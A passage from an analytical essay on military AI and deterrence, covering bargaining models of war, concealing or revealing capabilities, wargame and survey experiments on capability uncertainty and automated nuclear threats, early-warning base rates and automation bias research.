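A may prefer to fight even when nothing is hidden. Suppose everyone knows that B's integration is shallow this year and will be deep from next year. The territory yields 100 a year for four years, and the winner of a war gets all the remaining income. If A fights now, it expects 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230. If it waits, B can demand next year what it would then expect from war, which is 0.7 × 300 − 10 = 200 of the remaining 300. Even if B gave A all of this year's 100, A would get only 200 in total. B would promise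 to ask for less later, but nobody could enforce the promise.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post about the race to build superintelligent AI, treats commitment problems like this as more important than hidden information. These problems are probably less serious for command networks, because militaries tend to integrate AI into them gradually and unevenly, so a rival would seldom expect such a sharp change.

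### Why B cannot simply tell A

In the first example, a deep B could warn A that it is deep before A makes its offer. But a shallow B would give the same warning, because it would receive 60 instead of 30 if A believed it. A therefore has no reason to believe the warning. Fearon shows that in this kind of bargaining, an announcement normally changes neither A's offer nor the risk of war if there is no penalty for bluffing.

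Governments have ignored true warnings that could have been bluffs. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders gave such statements little weight because Russia had reason to make them whether or not it intended to fight. On 18 July, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

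More rounds of bargaining don't remove the difficulty. If B refused 30 and A responded by offering 60, a shallow B would learn to refuse 30 as well.

A costly action can be more convincing. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who broke them. In the example, a signal would have to cost a shallow B more than 30 to be believable. Mobilisation could cost that much, but it mostly shows that B is willing to fight and reveals very little about its software. It may also make war more likely. A real risk of war is partly what makes such an action convincing, because a less determined government would avoid that risk.

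B could instead prove its strength by letting A's officers inspect its battle network. If A still makes a single offer, B gains nothing, because A will offer the 60 that B already expects from war. Suppose that once A knows the truth, the two sides split equally what they gain by avoiding war, so that a deep B gets 70. But A may also learn from the inspection how to build better decoys and jammers, which could cut B's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.55. B would then get only 55 from a settlement, less than the 60 it expects from keeping its secret and fighting. With these numbers, B benefits from proving its strength only if doing so lowers its chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points.

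Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50 per cent if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in north-east Asia, and knew more than Russia did about how a decade of training and reform had improved Japan's relatively untested army. Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government refused to make real concessions.

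According to Fearon, Japan had no good way to correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians would not have believed a statement about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. If the Russians put their own chances at 90 per cent and Japan put its own at 50 per cent, the two estimates add up to 140 per cent. On the scale of the example, no settlement would then satisfy both sides unless their combined costs of war were at least 40.

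### Whether to conceal or reveal

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call a capability clandestine if it may stop working once a rival learns about it. A tank still works if the enemy has seen it, but a method of disabling enemy missiles may depend on a flaw that the enemy can fix. Keeping the method secret preserves it for war but makes it useless for deterrence, which means dissuading a rival from acting by threatening consequences. Robert Work described the Pentagon's policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

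Green and Long suggest two tests for deciding whether to reveal a capability: whether the owner could replace it, and how easily the rival could counter it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret because the Soviet Union could respond by building quieter ones. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans needed years to recover some of the lost ability. By contrast, the Reagan administration revealed in 1983 that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept such voice traffic was not unique, and the large, inflexible Soviet bureaucracy would have found it hard to change its procedures.

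*Conceal or Reveal*, a later article by Green and Long on long peacetime competition, similarly concludes that states are more likely to reveal a capability if others could duplicate it and the rival might struggle to counter it. In a crisis, states have more reason to conceal a capability, because they may need it within days and disclosing it may not persuade the rival before the rival has to decide.

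A government may be able to reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were hard to detect, and apparently fed it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft.

The United States has treated Maven in a similar way, whether or not anyone planned it. Officials have publicised its demonstrations and strike totals but have revealed much less about which kinds of camouflage fool the current image models, information that would be far more useful to an opponent. The models are probably worth concealing, because a rival can exploit a known blind spot with little effort. The existence of a common map or a faster approval process is safer to reveal, because a rival can copy the idea but can't easily stop it from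 working.

Strict secrecy can also leave a government's own negotiators uninformed. Green and Long write that the Pentagon divides its most sensitive programmes into compartments that few people can access, and that the few officials who know about many of them are usually very busy. In classified wargames, some players know a secret capability only as "magic pixie dust" that they must trust to work. A diplomat who knew as little could turn down a good settlement or threaten something the armed forces can't do.

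### Secret access to a rival's command system

Nuclear weapons are unusual because a state can reveal them without making them much less useful. An enemy that knows how many missiles a country has still can't be sure of stopping all of them. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites observe its bases. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that this openness helped keep the Cold War stable, because both superpowers could roughly foresee how terrible a war would be.

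Cyber operations depend much more on secrecy. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but software companies fixed the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. An attacker that has broken into a rival's nuclear command system can't describe the break-in convincingly without helping the rival fix the system. Gartzke and Lindsay worry that if the attacker stays silent, the rival may keep threatening nuclear retaliation without realising that the threat has weakened.

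In the bargaining example, suppose both sides know that B's network is deep and gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning. A's hackers then secretly sabotage the network, cutting B's chance to 40 per cent. B still refuses anything below 60, but A now expects 50 from war and won't accept the 40 that would leave. They fight, even though A knows B's true strength. If B knew about the sabotage, any split giving it between 30 and 50 would be at least as good as war for both sides.

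A settlement can become possible again if war would bring greater losses. In this example, one exists if the two sides' combined losses would be at least 30, and nuclear war would cause far more. But in a nuclear crisis, leaders may compete by raising the risk of war and waiting for the other side to back down. B's leaders might hold out because they think their forces will work, while A's hold out because they expect B's forces to fail.

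Gartzke and Lindsay think an attack that the target notices could be less dangerous than a hidden one, because the target might conclude that it is weaker than it thought and should compromise. They acknowledge that a frightened government might also respond by attacking. They add that in practice an attacker would find it very hard to turn a technical flaw into a usable weapon. The mechanism is convincing, but nobody outside the governments concerned can say how often they have hidden access to a rival's systems.

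### Keeping a rival guessing on purpose

A government may prefer to leave its strength unclear. In the first example, if A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is deep, it offers 60. A shallow B then gets 60 if it refuses to discuss its command system, but 30 if it admits that it is shallow. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that vague threats are hard to distinguish from bluffs, so they have little deterrent effect by themselves. But a weak state can still benefit from staying vague, because rivals can't tell it apart from strong states that are equally vague.

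Ambiguity stops working if too many weak states rely on it. If A learns that only half of the states that refuse to discuss their systems are strong, it goes back to offering 30, and war follows whenever B is deep. A strong state may then end up at war because other states bluffed. Bluffing can also provoke a build-up, as Khrushchev's boasts about missiles did.

A state can also use partial disclosure to waste a rival's money. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes revealing enough about a capability to make competitors spend on defences against something they only partly understand. This could work well with AI, because outsiders can rarely check claims about how a military has integrated it. But the disclosure could also lead the rival to plan for the worst, making the next crisis more dangerous.

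### Could AI make deterrence steadier by improving information?

AI could also reduce the ignorance that causes war in the bargaining example. Lonergan (2025) explains in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that deterrence is more likely to fail when governments have incomplete information or misunderstand each other. If AI helped them judge a rival's capabilities and intentions better, it would be "a boon for more effective deterrence", provided the algorithms were reliable and the data not too biased.

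Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be shallow or deep. With no other information, A offers 30, and war follows in the 50 crises out of 100 where B is deep. Now suppose A has intelligence software that classifies B correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether B is shallow or deep. A offers 60 when the software classifies B as deep and 30 otherwise, so war happens only in the 10 crises where the software misclassifies a deep B as shallow.

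The same software can make war more likely if A would otherwise have been cautious. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is deep, it offers 60 without the software and never fights. With the software, A makes the low offer whenever B is labelled "shallow". Of the 70 deep rivals in 100 crises, the software mislabels 14, and A ends up at war with all 14. Using the software is still rational for A, because it raises A's average result from 40 to about 44. Perfect information would prevent war in both cases, but B will try to keep A from getting it.

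*Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center report by a Harvard study group, describes possible future AI systems that could predict the outcome of military engagements with extreme precision. If two rivals shared such a system and trusted its prediction, they might agree on who would win and then settle their dispute. In practice, each would probably have its own system, with detailed data on its own forces and only estimates of the other's. This difference in information could lead the systems to different predictions, just as it led the governments to disagree, and the apparent precision of the predictions might make each government more stubborn.

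The study group also thinks that autonomous weapons could make threats more credible by letting states project power cheaply, without a large mobilisation. It warns that these weapons would also create new opportunities for unintended escalation. By Fearon's reasoning, however, if a threat requires little sacrifice, a state that does not mean to fight can make it too, so the rival learns less from it.

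Lonergan is sceptical of the hype about AI transforming deterrence, and doubts that its effect will be uniform. She thinks faster and more autonomous forces could make a threat of punishment more believable. But effective deterrence also requires reassuring a rival that it won't be attacked if it complies, and the rival may doubt this if leaders can't quickly withdraw authority from software. Secrecy also makes it hard for a state to show what its AI can do.

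She also discusses Edward Geist's argument that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by improving military deception. A state that is unsure where its rival's nuclear weapons are can't count on destroying them in a first strike, so poorer information could help deterrence hold here. In the same crisis, better information could therefore help two states settle a territorial dispute but also make one of them more confident about attacking the other's missiles.

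Better information would also help only if it changed leaders' minds about military strength. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a rival's refusal to back down in a crisis convinced leaders that they were less likely to win a war than they had thought, though leaders often revised their views of the rival's willingness to fight. He suggested that governments may disagree about relative power less because of secrets than because war is too complex for their analysts to predict. This seems especially likely with AI. Two military staffs could watch the same demonstration of a battle network and still disagree about who would win, because neither has seen such a network used against an equal opponent.

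## Experiments on how people act when a rival's capabilities are unknown

The bargaining examples assume that leaders weigh probabilities correctly and make the best offer they can. Real officials may not, and too few crises have occurred between countries with AI in their command networks to test the assumption against history. Researchers therefore use wargames, in which people play officials in an invented crisis, and survey experiments, in which people read a short scenario and say how they would react. With either method, researchers can randomly vary one fact, such as what people know about a rival's AI, and compare the resulting decisions.

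The most direct test of capability uncertainty is a wargame that CSIS ran in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, published in June 2024, describes how 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, handled a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Only some of them knew how far the rival had integrated AI.

### How the CSIS game worked

The players ran Green State, which had a treaty alliance with Orange State, a small country. Purple State had a maritime territorial dispute with Orange. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of the United States and China.

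CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and sent them to separate rooms, each with a facilitator. Both groups were given the same account of the crisis and the military balance, and the same goals, which were to deter Purple from attacking Green's allies and to avoid a wider war. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. The informed group learned how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's. The uninformed group knew that Purple had AI but not how it was built into Purple's decision-making.

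The players did not know that CSIS had scripted Purple to escalate in every round, whatever Green did. The script kept the two groups comparable, since both faced the same attacks. But because Green's choices could not change Purple's moves, the game measured what people chose, not whether their choices would have led to a bigger war.

In the first round there was a crisis but no fighting. Each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, with six each for diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. CSIS graded the six responses in each category from 1, the mildest, to 6.

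In the second round, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half got through, damaging a frigate, destroying an ammunition depot and killing as many as 20 Orange personnel, along with four military advisers from Green. Players now recommended a military response, named the layer of Purple's battle network it should affect, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

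In the third round Purple attacked both countries with conventional weapons. It hit Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber airfields, and tried to kill Orange's leaders. Green lost 10 per cent of its air and naval forces. Purple threatened to expand its strikes, possibly with nuclear weapons, if Green retaliated.

### What the players chose, and why

Knowledge of Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to overall strategy in the first round. Players in both groups mixed diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and the average strength of their responses was similar, but the pattern of responses differed. The table gives the counts that CSIS published and the remaining counts, calculated from its percentages.

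| Strength of response | Informed group | Uninformed group |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Level 3 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 | about 15 | about 11 |

Informed players thought Purple's AI would help it notice weak signals, so they could send quiet messages and stay on the defensive while they looked for a way out. Uninformed players preferred mid-level moves that would test Purple's capabilities and resolve. They also wanted more diplomatic contact because they believed both countries would be safer if each understood the other's AI. A level 3 response could be diplomatic, so they could test Purple more forcefully while increasing diplomatic contact.

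If the two averages really were about equal, the informed group's remaining choices must have been stronger than the uninformed group's. So not knowing may have pushed people towards the middle of the scale without making them more aggressive overall.

Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, but both saw risks. Informed players worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake the extra surveillance for preparations to attack. They reassured themselves that a model trained on past data, which would include a lot of surveillance and very few wars, would not predict a war. That is reasonable for some models, but a system with a fixed alarm threshold could still raise an alarm. Uninformed players feared that Purple would respond by deploying its own forces, but they accepted this risk because they needed the information.

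When the fighting started, informed players discussed attacking Purple's decision layer, mainly by deceiving the AI tools that advised its leaders. They hoped this would slow Purple down and give people on both sides time to think. CSIS is inconsistent about the processing layer. It lists processing among the informed group's preferred targets, but also says these players wanted to limit attacks on it because large data centres often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications.

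Uninformed players more often targeted the effects layer, meaning Purple's weapons, though the overall difference in targets was not statistically significant. They did not know how Purple made decisions, so they could not tell what an attack on its decision layer would achieve, but they knew a destroyed missile launcher could not fire back. They considered cyberattacks but preferred a physical strike that was quick, limited and visible to other countries. Some also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI giving advice based on old information.

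The groups also did not differ significantly in how they rated nuclear risk. In the second round, both groups expected limited conventional retaliation, and in the third, both saw a greater danger of conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces.

The significant difference was in the military response to Purple's large attack. Informed players chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way to stop. Uninformed players hit harder, though still without nuclear weapons. They called this "escalating to de-escalate" and hoped a strong blow would make up for what they didn't know and discourage further attacks. CSIS suggests that a state might in future escalate inadvertently by testing a rival's capabilities.

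### How far the numbers can be trusted

If 29 players each made three choices in the first round, there should have been 87 choices, but the percentages account for only 77 (14 is 36 per cent of 39, and 23 is about 60 per cent of 38). CSIS does not explain the gap, though three absent players and one blank answer would account for it. The ten missing choices could matter because the contrast in level 1 responses is between 10 and 4.

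A standard comparison of the two groups' shares gives a p-value of about 0.03 for level 3 responses and 0.09 for level 1. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if knowledge of Purple's AI had no effect. The level 3 result is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance, but comparing six levels makes it more likely that at least one will show a large gap by chance. A common correction for this would lower the threshold to about 0.008.

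The calculation also treats the 77 choices as independent, which they were not. Each player made up to three of them, and players talked to the others in their room. If there were four rooms, two for each group, and people in the same room tended slightly to choose alike, with a correlation of 0.05, the p-value for level 3 would rise from 0.03 to about 0.12. With two rooms, it would be about 0.20.

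The same problem affects the result from the third round. One persuasive colonel could have convinced a whole room to hit Purple hard. If two rooms differ only for reasons unrelated to AI, the uninformed room will still be the more aggressive one half the time. With two pairs of rooms, this would happen in both pairs a quarter of the time. A significance test that counts every player separately would make the result look much stronger than it is.

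With so few players, CSIS could also have missed real effects. A study with 14 or 15 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, for example if half of one group and more than nine in ten of the other make the same choice. CSIS found no significant difference in strategy or nuclear risk, but this is weak evidence that there was none. A study of 29 players is too small to establish CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it.

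The risk ratings could also miss a rise in the chance of a nuclear attack, because players were choosing which kind of response to expect. A score of 2 stood for limited conventional fighting, 4 for a limited nuclear attack and 6 for a large nuclear attack on civilians. Someone who thought the chance of a nuclear attack had risen from 1 to 10 per cent might still have chosen 2, because conventional fighting remained much more likely.

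It is also unclear whether the uninformed players were reacting to uncertainty. CSIS describes Purple's AI in the informed condition as "known and balanced", so those players apparently learned both what Purple had and that Green was not behind. The uninformed group knew neither. They may have hit harder because they feared that Purple was ahead, in which case players who knew that Purple was ahead might have done the same. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need different groups told that the rival is behind, level or ahead, and another group told nothing. CSIS acknowledges that it should test more levels of AI capability and recruit more players, including more from outside the United States.

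CSIS also presents the first round as evidence against the claim that AI creates a security dilemma. But that claim is mostly about what states do over months or years, such as buying weapons, shortening tests and giving software more authority. Green's players had a fixed set of forces and could only respond to a crisis that had already begun.

The players' reasons are probably more informative than the counts. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a wargame is valuable partly because it shows how people reach their decisions, particularly when it is played only once or twice. Officials who do not understand a rival's command system might plausibly attack its weapons instead, and a larger experiment could test this.

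### Secret access to a rival's nuclear command

A much larger set of games gave some players a secret advantage. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 people in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear rival. The players included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*.

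The researchers randomly gave each team one of four situations: a cyber exploit (a secret way into the rival's nuclear command, control and communications), a vulnerability in the team's own system, both, or, for the control group, neither. An even split would put about 29 teams in each situation, as many teams as CSIS had individual players. The game is about cyber operations, not AI, but it raises the same question of how people act when unsure what a new technology will do.

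Schneider and colleagues tested three predictions. Uncertainty might frighten teams with a vulnerability into using nuclear weapons before they lost control of them. It might also make teams hold back because they could not foresee the effects of a cyberattack. Or teams with an exploit might attack because they were too sure it would work.

The results mostly fit the prediction about overconfidence. Teams with an exploit were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert and to launch aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear arsenal. Fear of a vulnerability gave teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Vulnerable teams instead tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving lower-level commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or by relying on automation. These measures reduce the pressure to strike early but make an accidental launch more likely.

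The organisers had told players that the extent and duration of the exploit's effects were unclear. Schneider recalls in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that players "wished away the uncertainty". They were close to nuclear war, with no clear way to win or calm the crisis, and the exploit seemed to offer a way out. Players who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most likely to use it and to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

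One objection is that people given an unusual weapon in a game may assume they are supposed to use it. A real cabinet would also hear from technical staff who could explain why the attack might fail. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that the structure of a network determines whether a cyber operation against it is feasible and effective. A team that knows only that it has "an exploit" doesn't know that structure, so it may find it easier to be optimistic. But leaders in a real crisis could also get only a one-line summary of a programme that few people are allowed to discuss.

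These games suggest that better information does not always make crises safer. Teams with an exploit knew something their rival did not, but they mistakenly treated a possible advantage as certain and behaved more dangerously than teams without an exploit.

### Threatening to let a machine launch

A government can also try to remove a rival's doubts by announcing that it has handed a decision to software. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this in *Out of the Loop* with survey experiments on British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to give the Estonians certain kinds of military help.

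The researchers varied the warning at random. In one version, it was ambiguous, with no explicit nuclear threat. In another, Russia made an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, and in a third, an automated launch system would carry it out. Respondents judged how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would give in.

The theory behind the automated threat comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Automating a nuclear threat is meant to work the same way. Leaders may lose their nerve because retaliation would destroy their own country, but a computer will carry out the threat unless programmed not to.

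Explicit threats were more credible than ambiguous ones, and respondents were more willing to give in to them. This fits the view that a rival will have trouble telling a vague threat from a bluff. All three samples also gave some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call it "somewhat inconsistent".

Automated threats also had drawbacks for the country that made them. Compared with an ambiguous threat, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support higher military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. Members of the public, but not MPs, also thought an automated threat was more likely than a human one to end in accidental nuclear use. This perceived risk could discourage a government from building such a system, but it could also make the threat more frightening, which is the purpose of this kind of coercion.

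Survey respondents read that the threat involved an automated system, but in a real crisis NATO would have to work out whether the system existed, whether Russia had switched it on and whether a Russian officer could still stop it. If NATO doubted the claim, an automated threat might be no more credible than any other. Russia might then do something risky to prove that it was not bluffing.

### Games about one's own autonomous systems

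Players in a 2020 RAND wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment in a conventional conflict. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND calls the study exploratory, and it did not isolate the effect of uncertainty by giving one group less information than another. It does show how a signal could fail, because a rival who sees a ship start firing without waiting for orders may not realise that its owner meant this as a warning.

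RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This could be because an attack on a crewed ship would kill people and make retaliation more likely, which makes sending the ship a riskier commitment. But RAND reports that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment, so an ally and an enemy could draw different conclusions from the same drone.

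Players in a more recent game were much less willing to give up control. In autumn 2025, the journalist Joshua Keating took part in a Hoover Institution wargame on a Taiwan crisis, alongside congressional-style staffers and China specialists from both US parties. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a vice chair of China's Central Military Commission, the body that directs the PLA. His team had to decide whether to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area.

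The hub had never been used in combat and was 95 per cent accurate in tests. At that rate, it would get about two wrong if it had to classify 40 ships and aircraft in a day. The team switched it on but required a human to give the final order before it fired. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel anyway, killing some of those aboard, and the crisis became much worse.

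The malfunction is not evidence of how often real systems would fail, because the organisers can write a failure into a scenario. Every group in the Taiwan game kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, whereas vulnerable teams in the cyber game had turned to automation. One likely reason is that the cyber teams feared losing all ability to retaliate, while the Taiwan players stood to lose some seconds and perhaps some ships. People who would normally refuse to delegate to software may do so if they think they would otherwise be defenceless.

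The Hoover players were unsure about their own system, not their rival's, so their decisions can't confirm or contradict the CSIS result. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the CSIS experiment. RAND ran a later exercise, Robot Insurgency, in full with four groups of participants, who had to advise the US president on a massive cyberattack before anyone knew who was behind it. Repeating a scenario helps show whether a result depends on the particular participants. But all four groups began without knowing who the attacker was, so there was no informed group to compare them with.

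### When not knowing leads to force

Neither the CSIS game nor the cyber game supports the fear that ignorance alone pushes people to use nuclear weapons first. But both games involved rivals with large nuclear forces, which may explain part of the result. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states more confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems. A country with a few vulnerable missiles might react very differently to a rival whose AI it did not understand.

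How people responded to uncertainty seems to have depended on the choices still open to them. In the bargaining example, a government that feared a strong rival made a larger offer and avoided war. The uninformed CSIS players also turned to diplomacy before the fighting started, when they could still talk to Purple, watch it and test its reactions. After Purple had destroyed satellites and radars, they had less time for this. Once they thought they were at war, they used more force and tried to destroy Purple's weapons. If this result holds up in larger experiments, efforts to reduce uncertainty would do the most good before the first attack.

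The cyber game suggests that people can also become dangerous when they stop doubting too early. Schneider and colleagues connect this to an argument by the political scientists Mitzen and Schweller that leaders in dangerous situations want certainty so badly that they convince themselves they have it. If an intelligence report gave a 70 per cent chance that a rival's AI integration was shallow, leaders who wanted to attack might remember only the word "shallow". The extra information would then make war more likely, even if the report was accurate.

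A convincing experiment on these questions would need about 250 teams, more than twice as many as in the cyber game. The teams would be split into four groups, three facing a rival known to be behind, level or ahead, and one facing a rival whose capability is unknown. Each group would need about 63 teams to give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation). The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* urges governments and other funders to pay for more experimental wargames while the games can still affect policy.

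The group that knows it is behind may be the most important one to add. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Keating that the United States might integrate AI so much better than China that it could quickly win a war over Taiwan, which would put pressure on China to use nuclear weapons right away. Chinese leaders who were unsure how far behind they were might wait to see how the fighting went, but leaders who knew they were about to lose would have less reason to wait.

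## Speed, machine error and overreliance on AI advice

Players in the CSIS game knew that Purple had attacked because its missiles had already landed. Real leaders may have to act before anything lands, on a warning that software may have produced. To decide how seriously to take it, they need to know how good the software is and how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. Fear of a rival's hidden capabilities affects their decision by changing their estimate of that likelihood.

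### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a very good warning system catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.01 per cent of quiet days, or about once every 27 years. Suppose also that the officers on duty put the daily chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000. Over 10 million such days, there would be 100 attacks, almost all of which would set off the alarm, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be right only about 9 per cent of the time.

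If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the same alarm is correct about 91 per cent of the time. Statisticians call the chance of an attack before the alarm the prior.

A suspected capability can change the prior probability of an attack a lot. Suppose the officers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their rival has secretly built a command network fast enough to make a surprise attack tempting. They put the daily chance of attack at 1 in 1,000 if the rival has built the network and 1 in 100,000 if it has not. The weighted average is about 1 in 9,200, and an alarm is now right 52 per cent of the time.

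| What the officers believe about the rival | Daily chance of attack | True alarms in 10 million days | False alarms | Chance an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no fast network | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10% chance of a fast network | 1 in 9,200 | 1,089 | 1,000 | 52% |
| It has a fast network | 1 in 1,000 | 9,990 | 999 | 91% |

A one-in-ten suspicion about software that nobody has seen is therefore enough to raise the probability that the alarm is true from below half to 52 per cent. That figure is reasonable if the suspicion is. A worst-case planner, however, would assume that the fast network exists and treat the alarm as 91 per cent likely to be true.

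Officers also can't be sure of the false-alarm rate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that developers would have to train a learning system for nuclear warning on simulated attacks, because there is so little real data. In a crisis, both sides may move forces and jam radars in ways the training data didn't include. If this raised the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, an alarm would be right only half the time, even if the prior probability of an attack were 1 in 1,000.

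In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, falsely indicated an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, trusted his own judgement over the warning and reported a malfunction. Oko did not use machine learning, so the case shows the danger of relying on computer warnings in general. Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack that year, and an officer who thought one more likely than Petrov did could have believed the same alarm. Nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have responded to a report of an attack.

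A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If a radar with the same error rates also raises the alarm, the 9 per cent in the first row becomes 99.9 per cent. If the radar should be able to detect the missiles by then but shows nothing, the 9 per cent falls to about 0.01 per cent. But if both alarms come from the same model or the same corrupted data, the second adds almost no information, though an officer looking at two screens may think it confirms the first.

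### From a technical failure to escalation

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a 2023 CSET report by Hoffman and Kim, describes three ways AI failures could make a crisis worse, each leading to a different kind of escalation.

A cascading failure can cause accidental escalation. Suppose a naval base feeds false signals into a neighbouring country's air defence software to hide its own aircraft. The officers expect the software to lose track of some aircraft, but it labels everything in the sky as hostile, and a missile battery connected to it shoots down an airliner. Neither government wanted this, and the officers could hardly have predicted it because they didn't know what else the neighbour had connected to the software.

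Stock exchanges faced a similar problem in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. They responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that armed forces could restrict AI-driven operations when there are signs of dangerous escalation. But no authority can pause two hostile armed forces at once, as an exchange can with all trading in a share, so a commander who paused her own software would have to trust that the rival had done the same.

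Bad information can cause either inadvertent or accidental escalation, so Hoffman and Kim's matching of failures to kinds of escalation is only approximate. Suppose a model trained on a neighbour's peacetime patrols predicts that a warning shot will make the neighbour's aircraft turn back. If a commander fires one and the neighbour treats it as the start of a war, the escalation is inadvertent, because she meant to fire but relied on a wrong prediction of the effect. If the software instead labels a lost airliner as a bomber and she shoots it down, the escalation is accidental.

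Predictions about a rival's reactions are especially likely to be unreliable. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, contrast them with predictions of where a ballistic missile will land, which rely on well-understood physics and directly relevant data. Some uncertainty also remains however much data an army collects. For example, after a million tosses of a fair coin, an observer can be very sure that heads comes up half the time and still not know what the next toss will be.

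A government that discovers an enemy has hacked its military AI may deliberately escalate. Suppose technicians at a base find malicious code in the software that combines its radar tracks. They don't know how long it has been there or what else the intruder can switch off. If war seemed unlikely, they would repair the system. But a commander who thought war was about to start might prefer to attack while her network still worked. Gartzke and Lindsay hoped that a government that noticed such an intrusion would realise it was weak and seek a compromise. Its reaction probably depends on whether its leaders think they can safely wait.

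Hoffman and Kim present these as scenarios, so they can't say how often any would happen. They also describe a dilemma in which leaders who use AI to reduce their uncertainty about a rival become uncertain about when the AI will fail.

### Automation bias and the evidence for it

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that can be caused by automation bias, which means trusting a machine despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst ignores a launcher that the software hasn't marked with a yellow box. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

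In an experiment by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid did not flag and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with some or all of the aircraft's identifying features hidden. In the test rounds they had 7 or 10 seconds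 to answer.

After most answers, participants received advice and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. There were eight kinds of advice and a control condition without advice.

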